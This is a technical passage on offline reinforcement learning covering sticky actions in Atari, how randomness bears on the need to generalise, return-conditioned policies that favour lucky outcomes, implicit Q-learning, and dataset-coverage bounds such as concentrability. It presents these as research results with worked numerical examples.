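In the three-cell column with a stickiness of 0.25, the value of choosing down in cell 2 depends on the agent's previous move. If the agent has just moved down, choosing down again is certain to work and is worth 0.90. If it has just moved up, it has a one-in-four chance of moving up again to cell 1, where it has another one-in-four chance of leaving through the top with nothing. Choosing down in cell 2 is therefore worth only 0.81.

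An offline learner that observes only the cell number will learn a mixture of 0.90 and 0.81, weighted by how often the behaviour policy had been moving up. A policy that always chooses down arrives in cell 2 only from above, so its correct value there is 0.90. The error is small, but more data from the same behaviour policy would not remove it.

Atari agents usually see the last four frames but not the last action, which movement on the screen only partly reveals. This missing information can matter. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes an agent that predicts its own actions to learn which features of the screen it controls. When the game repeats an old action, the label for this prediction is wrong. The researchers attribute a slight fall in the agent's average score under sticky actions to these wrong labels.

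### What sticky actions did to the scores

Machado and colleagues trained the Brute, the deep Q-network and a linear method on five games, with and without sticky actions. The linear method learns a weight for each of many hand-designed features of the screen. Each run lasted 50 million frames, and its score is the average over the last 100 episodes. The table gives means over 24 runs for the Brute and the linear method and over 5 runs for the deep Q-network.

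| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | Linear, deterministic | Linear, sticky | Deep Q-network, deterministic | Deep Q-network, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
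| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

On *Asterix*, the Brute lost 96 per cent of its score and fell from first place to last, while the deep Q-network lost 11 per cent. The linear method lost nearly a fifth of its score on *Asterix* and *Space Invaders*, far less than the Brute.

The Brute trained with sticky actions from the beginning and could explore for all 50 million frames, so it was not just replaying action sequences learned in a game without sticky actions. It failed because the probability of repeating a history shrinks exponentially with the history's length. Almost every history was new, and the Brute cannot apply what it learned in one history to another. The other two methods apply what they learn from one screen to similar ones.

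Later results differ on how much sticky actions lower the scores of an agent that does generalise. In *Dopamine*, a software package that turns sticky actions on by default, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) found that sticky actions typically lower scores but leave the stronger of two agents ahead. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) compared versions of MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human 100 per cent. The version with sticky actions had a mean score of 2,184 per cent, almost the same as the 2,188 per cent of the original, which trained without them and started its tests with up to 30 no-ops. Their medians were 742 and 693 per cent respectively.

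The effect is larger in games that need long, precise sequences. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) found that removing sticky actions made *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall* much easier. Their main algorithm first searches the deterministic game by saving promising positions, exploring onwards from them, and keeping the best script to reach each one. This search found scripts with superhuman scores in all 55 games they searched.

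A script of this kind fails under sticky actions, so in eleven of the hardest games they used the scripts as demonstrations to train closed-loop policies with sticky actions on. These policies beat the average human in all eleven. They averaged 43,791 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 24,758 for the scripts, but 7,588 in *Gravitar*, compared with 13,385 for the scripts. The search took 2 billion frames per game, and training the policies took another 10 billion in most games.

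Ecoffet and colleagues also describe a case in which such a conversion would be impossible. A robot must cross a busy road. A search that can return to saved states will eventually find a lucky run between the cars, but no policy can repeat it reliably because the traffic is different each time. The safe route is a distant overpass, which the search discards because it is longer.

### Sticky actions in offline data

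The standard offline data also includes sticky actions. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced the DQN Replay Dataset, which records deep Q-networks training on 60 games, with 200 million frames per training run and a stickiness of 0.25. An agent that replays the actions from the best episode in this dataset will soon reach states that differ from the recorded ones. However, sticky actions do not provide data on the actions the behaviour policy avoids, which is why they made little difference in the tandem experiments.

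Outside Atari, Prudencio and colleagues found that offline benchmarks still had too few datasets with random dynamics, which are common in real applications such as healthcare and economics. *STORI* (2025) modifies four Atari games so that researchers can control several types of randomness separately in tests.

Atari papers still differ in their use of sticky actions. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) uses them in all 57 games it reports, whereas *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) uses a stickiness of 0.25 in some runs and none in others. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also includes runs with and without stickiness, and notes for several of those without it that the ball or the opponent reacts to the agent. Such reactions do not prevent memorisation in a deterministic game, because the same actions always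 produce the same reactions. Scores may not be comparable even among papers that use sticky actions. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) lets its agents choose from the full set of buttons, while most research with sticky actions still offers only the buttons that have a function in the particular game, which should make learning easier.

### Counting what an agent would have to memorise

Starting each episode with 0 to 30 no-ops gives 31 possible starting states. An agent could memorise an action sequence for each and would only have to recognise which start it had been given. If each start is equally likely, a log needs about 125 episodes on average to include all 31. Real logs are much larger. Even if every episode ran to a limit of 30 minutes, or 108,000 frames, a log of 200 million frames would contain about 1,850 episodes, or about 60 per starting state. In an otherwise deterministic game,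 the agent could replay the best of those 60 episodes for each start.

With up to 499 no-ops, the log would need about 3,400 episodes on average to contain every start. That is harder but still feasible, since the amount of data needed grows only a little faster than the number of starts.

Sticky actions change the calculation because their effects multiply. Take a script without frame skipping in which the action changes m times. Each change takes effect immediately with probability 0.75, and frames on which the action stays the same cannot go wrong. The whole script therefore runs exactly as written with probability 0.75ᵐ:

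| Action changes | Probability that the script runs exactly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 10 | 5.6% |
| 20 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3 in 10¹³ |

Frame skipping doesn't change these figures if the random draw happens on every frame, because each new action must still take effect on its first frame. A five-minute episode has 18,000 frames, or 3,600 decisions at five frames each. If one decision in ten changes the action, the probability that the script runs exactly as written is about 1 in 10⁴⁵.

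A larger collection of scripts does not help. If each change of action is either on time or late, the number of possible timings doubles with every change, and 20 changes allow more than a million. The exception is a script with no changes, because, as Hausknecht and Stone note, repeated actions do not affect an agent that only ever presses one button.

### Does randomness make generalisation necessary?

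It is tempting to conclude from these numbers that any random environment forces an offline agent to generalise. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Chance makes every evaluation episode different.
2. These differences take the agent to states that the log does not contain.
3. In those states, the choice of action affects the return, and the right choice is not the same everywhere.
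4. The agent has no information about those states except what it learned in other states.

If all four conditions hold, an agent can score well only by generalising. The last condition is close to a definition of the offline setting, and fails only if the agent has outside knowledge, such as the exact rules of the game. The other three need checking in each environment.

The step from different episodes to unseen states is the weakest, because the million timings above are different sequences of actions, and different sequences often lead to the same state. Suppose an agent in a long corridor switches 20 times between walking right and standing still. Starting late puts it behind the scripted position and stopping late puts it ahead, so only the difference between the two kinds of delay affects where it ends up. With a stickiness of 0.25, this difference has a standard deviation of about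 three cells, so the agent nearly always ends within ten cells of the scripted position. A log with a few hundred episodes would contain almost all of these positions but hardly any of the million timings.

The Brute distinguishes states by their history, so it cannot benefit when paths rejoin like this. Its collapse therefore overstates how much harder randomness makes the task for a learner that recognises a state when it returns to it.

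Trajectories that diverge are less likely to reach the same state again when the differences between them persist. In the game *Amidar*, the player walks along a grid of 88 line segments and fills in each one, and a filled segment stays filled. Each segment is either filled or unfilled, so there are 2⁸⁸ possible boards, about 3 × 10²⁶, not counting the positions of the player and the five enemies. The player cannot reach all of these boards, but no dataset could hold more than a tiny fraction of the reachable ones.

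An agent in a small environment can face a lot of randomness without meeting any new situations. With sticky actions, the three-cell column has at most six combinations of cell and previous action, and a few dozen episodes from the coin-tossing policy would probably record every one that can occur. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar point about a small grid world. A tabular agent could visit every state reachable from the start and act well in all of them, but most people would not say that it generalises.

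The premise about actions can fail as well. If the same action is right in every state, as in Lineworld, the agent only has to learn that action, which will be right wherever chance takes it. Mistakes also do less harm in some games. Under sticky actions, the Brute kept 38 per cent of its *Beam Rider* score but only 4 per cent of its *Asterix* score.

### Generalisation without randomness

A deterministic environment can still require generalisation. Replaying the best recorded episode only matches the best recorded score, and there are two ways to do better. The agent can join pieces of recorded episodes at states they share, and a table is enough for this, as when Q-learning shortened the seven-move walk to three moves. Otherwise, it has to take actions that are not in the log and predict their consequences from similar cases, which is generalisation.

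Machado and colleagues' results on deterministic games show how much this can help, although their agents learned online. After 50 million frames each, the deep Q-network scored 4,687 on *Beam Rider* against the Brute's 1,132, and 32.2 on *Freeway* against 1.1. The Brute could repeat anything it had found, but it could not use what it had learned in one part of the game to explore another.

The size of the state space has a similar effect. As Prudencio and colleagues point out, no agent can visit every state of a continuous space. If episodes can start anywhere in such a space, the agent will meet unseen states even if the environment is deterministic. The same holds when each episode uses a new level of a game.

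A deterministic game can also look random to the agent. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) gives the example of *Kung Fu Master*. After the player defeats a group of opponents, the screen always looks the same, but different groups may come next. The next group depends on the game's internal state, which an agent cannot work out from the last four frames alone. A fixed sequence of actions would still work, but an agent that responds to the screen has to prepare for several possible groups.

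Determinism also does not ensure that an agent memorises well, as the four-cell column showed. Witty and colleagues trained a deep Q-network on a deterministic copy of *Amidar* and found a related weakness. The network played well from the usual start, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude when they filled in one line segment before the game began. This change did not make the task harder, since it left the board slightly closer to completion.

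Starting each training episode with 50 random actions almost doubled that agent's total reward on boards that the experimenters had altered and on positions taken from human play. Training for longer on the unvaried game raised its score on that game but slightly reduced its ability to cope with changes. In this case, randomness in training improved generalisation by making the agent's experience more varied.

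Randomness therefore creates a need to generalise when its effects persist and combine into more states than the dataset can hold, and those states require different actions. Long Atari games with sticky actions meet these conditions, but a small tabular environment or a corridor where paths soon rejoin does not. Even without such randomness, an agent needs to generalise if it has to improve on its data with actions the dataset lacks, or if starting states vary over a space too large to record. It does not need to generalise if it only has to match the best recorded episode in a deterministic environment with one start, or a few starts that the dataset covers.

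## When the data records one outcome of a chance event

Randomness also causes problems during training. One recorded transition is enough to show what an action does in a given state if the environment is deterministic, but in a stochastic environment it shows only one of several possible outcomes. A learner that relies on that transition can overestimate an action that happened to turn out well.

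Suppose an agent has two actions, each of which gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the dataset contains one try of each. Both actions have an expected reward of 0. In three of the four equally likely datasets, at least one action gave +1, so the larger recorded reward averages (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5. A learner that picks the action with the larger recorded reward therefore overestimates its value by 0.5 on average. The effect resembles the overestimation of unseen actions, except that here the dataset contains every action and every recorded reward is correct.

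### Chance and missing data

Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, defines aleatoric uncertainty as the inherent randomness of a process, which no amount of data can remove, and epistemic uncertainty as the kind that comes from too little data. In this example, uncertainty about whether the next try pays +1 is aleatoric, while uncertainty about each action's average payoff is epistemic, because more tries would reduce it. With 100 tries of each action, the larger average would exceed the true value by only about 0.06.

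The error of 0.5 is therefore epistemic, although chance caused it. If the outcomes of an action have standard deviation σ, the average of n tries has standard deviation σ/√n, so an action with twice the standard deviation needs four times as many tries for the same accuracy.

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* that "uncertainty" in offline learning often means the epistemic kind. Pessimism should respond to that kind, because a penalty for missing data shrinks as data accumulate, while a penalty for the spread of outcomes never goes away. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0 or 8 with equal chance, so its mean and standard deviation are both 4, and another always gives 3. Subtracting half a standard deviation gives the risky action a score of 2, so the agent chooses the safe one however much data it has. Özalp reports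 that pessimism about aleatoric uncertainty makes agents risk-averse in an algorithm for online learning. Some users may want that, but it lowers the expected return.

### Asking for a lucky return

Some offline methods train a policy to match a desired result, without estimating values. The best known is Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021. It uses a transformer to predict the next recorded action from the preceding states and actions and the return the agent went on to earn. In evaluation, the user supplies a high target return and the agent takes the predicted action. The method amounts to behaviour cloning with the return as an extra input.

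Suppose a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, while a safe action always pays 3. If the log contains 1,000 tries of each, about 100 of the gambles will have paid 10, and none of the safe actions will have. A policy trained on this log and given a target return of 10 therefore always gambles, and it averages 1 instead of 3.

More data do not help. By Bayes' rule, the policy learns

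P(action | return = 10) ∝ P(action in the data) × P(return = 10 | action)

and this formula leaves out what the action earns when it misses the target. A larger log only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. In a deterministic environment the problem disappears, because an action that once led to a return of 10 will do so again.

Lowering the target to 3 would solve this example, but only because the gamble never pays 3. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a case in which no such target exists. One of its three actions always pays 1. The other two are gambles, only one of which ever pays 1, and that one does so half the time but averages −2.5. The data contain all three actions equally often, so among the episodes that earned 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used the gamble. A policy given a target of 1 copies those proportions and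 averages (2/3 × 1) − (1/3 × 2.5) ≈ −0.17.

Paster and colleagues then prove that, with unlimited data and a perfect fit, such a policy achieves a target consistently if and only if knowing that an episode hit the target does not change the environment's transition probabilities. The target of 10 violates this condition because the gamble wins one time in ten overall but in every episode that earned 10.

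Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with an average that excludes luck. It has three stages:

1. One network sorts episodes into clusters while a second tries to predict the environment's next state from the current state, the action and the cluster. Training penalises clusters that improve this prediction, so they cannot encode luck. It also rewards clusters that help to predict the agent's actions, since otherwise a single cluster for everything would do.
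2. Another network learns the average return of each cluster.
3. The policy trains as before, but with these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the example with the payoff of 10, all gambles would ideally fall in one cluster with an average of 1, and all safe actions in another with an average of 3. The highest available target is then 3, which leads to the safe action.

Paster and colleagues tested this on their gambling task, on Connect Four against an opponent that fails to play in the rightmost column 20 per cent of the time, and on a simplified version of the sliding-tile game *2048*. The best possible average return in all three is 1.

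| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| *2048* | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's text gives Decision Transformer's best Connect Four result as 0.2, not 0.8, so its ranking against conservative Q-learning is uncertain. On *2048*, using all 5 million frames instead of 5 per cent of them did not improve the return-conditioned policy. ESPER's results moved closer to their targets, but the method depends on a good model of the environment, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

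*GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) states the same condition, citing the original paper and a 2023 paper by Yang and colleagues, and applies it to agents that learn to reach goals. Such agents often train by hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal all along. This also selects for lucky outcomes, because the goal is chosen after the chance event. *GTRL* reduces the weight of a relabelled goal if the action's other outcomes would have made it harder to reach. It limits the initial weights to between 0.5 and 2, so the correction is partial. For example, a goal that only one outcome in ten can reach would need a weight of 0.1.

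### How implicit Q-learning separates choice from chance

Conservative Q-learning solved the gambling task because it averages over outcomes before it compares actions. Implicit Q-learning, from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, makes this separation explicit. It estimates the value of the best recorded action without ever evaluating an unrecorded one, and for this it uses the expectile loss

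L_τ(u) = |τ − 1(u < 0)| × u²

Here u is the target minus the estimate, and 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, an estimate that is too low is penalised nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the estimate is pulled towards the higher targets. The estimate equals the average target when τ = 0.5 and approaches the largest target as τ approaches 1.

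Applying this loss directly to the action values would reward luck. With τ = 0.9, the value of the gamble that pays 10 one time in ten would settle at 5. The wins lie 5 above that estimate and the losses 5 below it, and they balance because losses are nine times as common but wins count nine times as much. The safe action is worth 3, so the agent would gamble. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore train two functions, a state value V and an action value Q, with different losses:

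L_V = E[L_τ(Q(s, a) − V(s))]

L_Q = E[(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²]

E is an average over the dataset. The squared loss for Q averages over the chance in rewards and next states. The expectile loss for V gives more weight to the best recorded actions, since the agent can choose its action. In the example, Q converges to 1 for the gamble and 3 for the safe action. If both actions are equally common in the data, V converges to 2.8.

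The policy then learns by cloning the recorded actions, each weighted by exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). With β = 3, a safe action gets about 400 times the weight of a gamble (exp(3 × 2)), so the agent gambles about once in 400 decisions.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the method in a small U-shaped maze where each move had a 25 per cent chance of sending the agent to a random state. The dataset contained one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. The learned values came close to the correct ones, while a method that only estimated the behaviour policy's values produced a poor policy. In a maze this small, 100 trajectories pass through the same states many times, which makes it easy to average over the random outcomes.

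### Why averaging needs generalisation

The squared loss gives the true average only if there is no sampling error, which Kostrikov and colleagues explicitly assume. In a large environment, almost every state-action pair in the log may appear only once. The squared error on a single sample is smallest when the prediction equals that sample, so the network cannot average over outcomes unless it pools similar states.

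Suppose the log contains 1,000 similar but distinct states, each visited once. The agent gambled in 500 of them and won a reward of 10 in 50 of those. In the other 500, it took the safe reward of 3. If the Q network pools these states, it learns a value of 1 for gambling and 3 for the safe action, as before.

If the Q network fits every sample exactly while V and the policy still pool, Q is 10 for the 50 lucky gambles, 0 for the other 450 and 3 for the safe actions. V settles at about 4.3, which is more than either action is worth, so Q is below V for every safe action and far above it for every lucky gamble. With β = 3 and the cap of 100 that Kostrikov and colleagues place on the weights, the lucky gambles have a total weight of 5,000 and the safe actions about 11. The policy therefore gambles more than 99 per cent of the time. Decision Transformer fails in the same way, and this method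 was designed to avoid that failure.

An offline agent in a large random environment therefore has to generalise to learn correct values, as well as to act in unseen states. But it can also pool outcomes from states that differ in ways that matter. If one gamble in ten gave a reward of 10, the reward may be random, or a tenth of the states may have a feature that makes the gamble succeed every time. When each state appears only once, both explanations can fit the log perfectly. Pooling is right if the reward is random, but it hides a valuable pattern if the feature is real. Which explanation the network learns depends on which states it represents as similar.

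### Mazes with random teleporters

Few offline benchmarks have the random dynamics needed to test this. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a collection of tasks in which an agent learns from unlabelled trajectories to reach any given goal, includes mazes with teleporters for this purpose. An agent that enters a black hole comes out of one of three white holes at random. One of these is a dead end, but a trajectory with a lucky exit makes the teleporter look like a short cut.

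The benchmark includes goal-reaching versions of implicit Q-learning and of a simpler variant, implicit V-learning. Implicit V-learning has no Q function and applies the expectile loss to the values of next states, so its value estimates don't separate good actions from lucky outcomes. HIQL builds on implicit V-learning by also choosing intermediate goals. The table gives success rates in per cent on the five datasets where the agent observes its position directly. In the "navigate" data a noisy expert travels between random goals, "stitch" contains only short pieces of routes, and "explore" contains random movement. The last column gives results for BGP, a method from *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026).

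| Agent and data | Implicit Q-learning | Implicit V-learning | HIQL | BGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, navigate | 24 | 45 | 18 | 99 |
| Point, stitch | 25 | 44 | 34 | 98 |
| Four-legged, navigate | 35 | 39 | 42 | 90 |
| Four-legged, stitch | 17 | 39 | 36 | 92 |
| Four-legged, explore | 7 | 32 | 34 | 93 |

HIQL reached 42 per cent here with the four-legged agent and navigate data, compared with 91 per cent in a maze of the same size without teleporters. Park and colleagues attribute such drops to the optimism of methods without a Q function. But implicit V-learning also has no Q function, and it beat implicit Q-learning on all five datasets. Chowdhury and colleagues also found implicit V-learning ahead in 2026, averaging 38.0 per cent over four teleporter tasks to implicit Q-learning's 26.2 per cent.

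A success rate near one-third may come from luck, so these results do not refute the case for separating the effects of an agent's choices from chance. Bae and colleagues found that HIQL reached about 33 per cent on stitch data by relying on chance teleports. Implicit Q-learning also has weaknesses unrelated to randomness. With the four-legged agent in the maze without teleporters, it scored 7 per cent on stitch data, while implicit V-learning scored 18 per cent. On navigate data, implicit Q-learning led by 34 per cent to 16.

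Bae and colleagues isolated the effect of randomness by collecting new datasets with zero to four teleporters (black holes) and the same random seed, so that only the dynamics differed. On navigate data, HIQL did well without teleporters but got much worse as their number rose, while BGP's success rate hardly fell.

BGP first trains a model to predict the next five steps and uses the places where the future is hardest to predict as landmarks. It then plans a route between them. The weight of each link depends on all the places that recorded trajectories reached after it, including the bad ones. Replacing this weight with an ordinary learned distance cut the average success rate on two teleporter datasets from 91 to 44 per cent. The rule is stricter than averaging, because one outcome with no route to the goal rules out the link, however unlikely that outcome is. This suits a maze with a safe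 way round, but the rule would also reject a risk worth taking.

Chowdhury and colleagues studied a different source of optimism, in methods that estimate the value of a long route by joining two shorter ones. Suppose an action leads with equal chance to a place one step from the goal or to the start of a ten-step corridor. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true value is 0.938, but the joining rule gives 0.980 because it treats the lucky transition as one the agent can choose. More data do not close this gap. Adding a target that averages over next states raised the average success rate on the four teleporter tasks from 32.5 to 42.2 per cent, but most attempts still failed. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* makes a similar assumption. It proves an exact guarantee for deterministic dynamics, and its 2026 text notes that the guarantee fails at teleporters, where repeating an action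 may not repeat the recorded outcome.

OGBench therefore includes experiments on offline learning under random dynamics, but they are limited. The black holes stay in fixed places, so many trajectories can record the same chance event, and a learner needs to pool data only from nearby positions. Powderworld, a drawing task in the same benchmark, is closer to the case of 1,000 states each visited once. Its simulated powders move mostly at random on a grid of 32 by 32 cells, so the same state should rarely recur. Implicit V-learning performed best there as well. However, the agent must also learn to represent very complex images, so the scores do not isolate the effect of chance.

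## Defining and measuring dataset coverage

An offline learner needs at least one example of an action to judge it, and repeated examples to average out chance. Theorists use the concentrability coefficient to measure how well a dataset covers the relevant states and actions. It compares how often a policy visits each state-action pair with how often that pair appears in the data.

Let d_π(s, a) be the visitation distribution of policy π, and let μ(s, a) be that of the data. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define the coefficient of π as the smallest number C_π that satisfies

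d_π(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C_π

for every state and action. The coefficient is therefore the largest ratio between the two. In the three-cell column, the policy that always moves down has a coefficient of 4 on the coin-tosser's data, where the rewarding move is four times rarer.

### Covering every policy or only the best one

Uniform concentrability takes the largest coefficient over all policies, including bad ones. Single-policy concentrability uses only the coefficient of the best policy, C, and can be much smaller.

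In a chain of ten steps with two possible moves at each, the correct move leads to the next step and the wrong one ends the episode with no reward. The tenth correct move earns a reward of 1. The best policy makes that move in every episode. A behaviour policy that chooses correctly half the time makes it in one episode out of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the ratio of the best policy's probability of making the move to the behaviour policy's is 1,024. If the behaviour policy chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time, it makes the tenth move in 35 per cent of episodes, and the ratio falls to about 2.9. These ratios compare the two policies separately at each step, as Yin and Wang (2021) do in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*.

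The uniform coefficient must also allow for a policy that makes nine correct moves and then a wrong one.

| Correct moves in the data | Coefficient of the best policy | Uniform coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 25.8 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 109 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

Perfect data cover the best policy completely but contain no wrong moves. Data from moves chosen by coin toss cover neither the best policy nor the wrong moves well, since they rarely get far along the chain. The uniform coefficient is lowest when 90 per cent of the moves are correct, because the data can include a mistake at the far end only after many correct moves.

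Uniform coverage also becomes harder as the number of actions grows. With a single starting state and the 18 actions of an Atari controller, at least one action makes up no more than one eighteenth of the data at the first step. A policy that always starts with that action has a coefficient of at least 18 in any dataset, although the best policy's coefficient can still be 1.

### How much data a table needs

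Suppose the environment has S states, few enough for a table, and the log contains N transitions with rewards between 0 and 1. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that their pessimistic algorithm falls short of the best policy's expected return by at most

√( S C / ((1 − γ)⁵ N) )

leaving out constants and logarithms. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than about

√( S (C − 1) / ((1 − γ)³ N) ) + S / ((1 − γ)² N)

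on every problem with the same coefficient. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter, and equals 100 when γ is 0.99.

The upper bound falls with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as much data. The data required to reach a given bound also grow in proportion to C, so a log with a coefficient of 1,024 needs about 350 times as many transitions as one with a coefficient of 2.9. The last term of the lower bound remains even when C is 1, because a log of perfect play can miss some states by chance, and the learner has nothing to copy there.

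At γ = 0.99, the two bounds on the amount of data needed differ by a factor of 10,000. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) removed this discrepancy with a pessimistic method that estimates the transition probabilities and plans with them. Its guarantee matches the best achievable rate at any target accuracy, including the coarse accuracies that small datasets allow. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether methods that never estimate those probabilities, such as Q-learning, can achieve the same guarantee in every regime while keeping their lower memory use.

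Suppose a log holds 1,000 decisions in a one-step problem. The best action always pays 0.5 and accounts for 910 of them. The other 90 actions appear once each and pay 1 with probability a quarter, otherwise nothing. About 22 of them will have paid 1 in the log, so a learner that picks the action with the highest average reward will choose one of these and earn 0.25 on average. Rashidinejad and colleagues, whose example this follows, prove that more data does not remove the problem. For any dataset size of 500 or more decisions, there is a problem in which the best action makes up over 90 per cent of the data and this rule still earns almost 0.3 less than the best action on average.

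Their remedy subtracts a penalty from each average:

b = √( log(2A/δ) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of times the action appears in the log, A is the number of actions, and δ is the accepted probability that some estimate is off by more than its penalty. With 91 actions and δ = 0.001, the penalty is 0.08 for the best action and 2.5 for an action tried once. The best action scores 0.42, and an action that gave a reward of 1 on its only try scores −1.5. An action that gave a reward of 1 every time would need 18 tries to score higher than the best action.

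Let L(a) be the average reward of action a minus its penalty. If every average lies within its penalty of the true mean r(a), then L(a) is never above r(a), and

r(best) − r(chosen) ≤ r(best) − L(chosen) ≤ r(best) − L(best) ≤ 2b(best)

The middle step holds because the learner chose the action with the largest L. Only the best action's penalty appears at the end, so poor coverage of the other actions does not increase the loss. The log contains the best action at least N/C times on average, so the bound shrinks like √(C/N).

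In a problem with many steps, the algorithm subtracts the penalty at every update:

Q(s, a) ← average reward − b(s, a) + γ × average value of the next state

Bootstrapping then carries the penalties back to earlier steps, and the total loss is at most about twice the penalties along the best policy's path. The same argument works for any other policy, so the learner does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover, even if they don't cover the best one.

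Copying the most common action can do better or worse than pessimistic learning. In a one-step problem with one state, copying works extremely well if the best action makes up more than half of the data. With several states, a coefficient of 1.2 allows a wrong action to be the most common in about a fifth of them, and copying then loses 0.2 on average however large the dataset is. The pessimistic learner's loss still falls towards zero because it uses the recorded rewards.

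### When the coefficient is infinite

If the best policy takes an action that the behaviour policy never takes in that state, the ratio's denominator is zero. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that reliable improvement towards the best policy is then impossible without further assumptions. Collecting more data from the same behaviour policy doesn't help.

Yin and Wang bound the learner's permanent loss by adding an imaginary dead-end state with no reward and redirecting every unrecorded action to it. With rewards of at most 1 per step, the permanent loss is at most the expected number of steps that the best policy would then go without reward. If the behaviour policy in the ten-step chain always errs at step seven, the log lacks the correct moves at steps seven to ten, so the bound is 4. The actual loss is 1, because only the last move earns a reward.

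The loss can be small even when the coefficient is infinite. If the missing action lies on a path that the best policy takes once in 1,000 episodes, ignoring it lowers the average return by at most a thousandth of the largest possible return. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that their analysis can leave out such rare state-action pairs and add their total probability to the bound.

The coefficient also ignores similarity between states. In Lineworld, the best policy's coefficient on the superhard dataset is infinite because the dataset contains no move to the right in half of the states. Yet the method of Ran and colleagues solved the task by using actions from neighbouring states. With continuous actions, the coefficient is normally infinite. If a policy always applies one exact force in a given state, data with varied forces will almost never contain that force, even if they contain many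 values close to it.

### Why coverage is not enough with function approximation

A learner that generalises across states might be expected to need less coverage, and supervised learning supports this hope. If the correct answer is a linear function of d known features, and the training data vary in every feature direction, a modest number of examples gives accurate predictions everywhere. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) asked in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* whether the same is true offline. They made two generous assumptions:

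- The value function of every policy is exactly linear in d known features.
- The data vary equally in all d feature directions, which is the best possible spread.

They proved that any algorithm still needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value with reasonable accuracy, where d is the number of features and H is the length of an episode. With 20 features and 10 steps, that is roughly ten billion samples for an environment with only 110 states.

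In their construction, each step has d/2 ordinary states, which appear in the data, and one hidden state, which never does. The hidden state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features divided by √(d/2). Since values are linear in the features and the ordinary states have equal values, the hidden state's value is √(d/2) times that of each ordinary state. One action leads from every state to the next step's hidden state, so each ordinary state has the same value as that hidden state. With 20 features, values grow by a factor of √10 at each step back from the end, or a factor of 100,000 over ten steps.

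The only informative data are the rewards at the last step, which are +1 or −1 with an average of either 0 or 0.00001. An agent that starts in the hidden state earns nothing if the average is 0 and earns 1 if it is 0.00001. Telling the two cases apart means detecting a bias of one in 100,000, which takes about ten billion samples. A tiny error at the last step therefore becomes a large one at the first, much as one wrong value spread through the four-cell column.

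The data in this example vary in every feature direction but omit the hidden states, so the concentrability coefficient is infinite. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) gives an example without this gap in coverage. The uniform coefficient is at most 16, so the data cover every policy, and the learner has just two candidate value functions, one of which is correct for every policy. Even so, the number of samples any algorithm needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

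Here the agent makes only one real choice, at the start, between a safe action worth 3/8 and a gamble. The gamble leads to a random state in a particular subset of the intermediate states, and from there to state X, worth 1, with probability α, or otherwise to state Y, worth 0. The gamble is better than the safe action if α is 1/2 and worse if α is 1/4.

The data mix the special states with ordinary intermediate states that the agent can never reach. Those lead to a third state, Z, or to Y. The numbers are chosen so that the log looks the same in both cases:

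| | Gamble is worse | Gamble is better |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are special | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from a special state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from an ordinary state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of recorded outcomes that are X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share that are Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Share that are Y | 1/2 | 1/2 |

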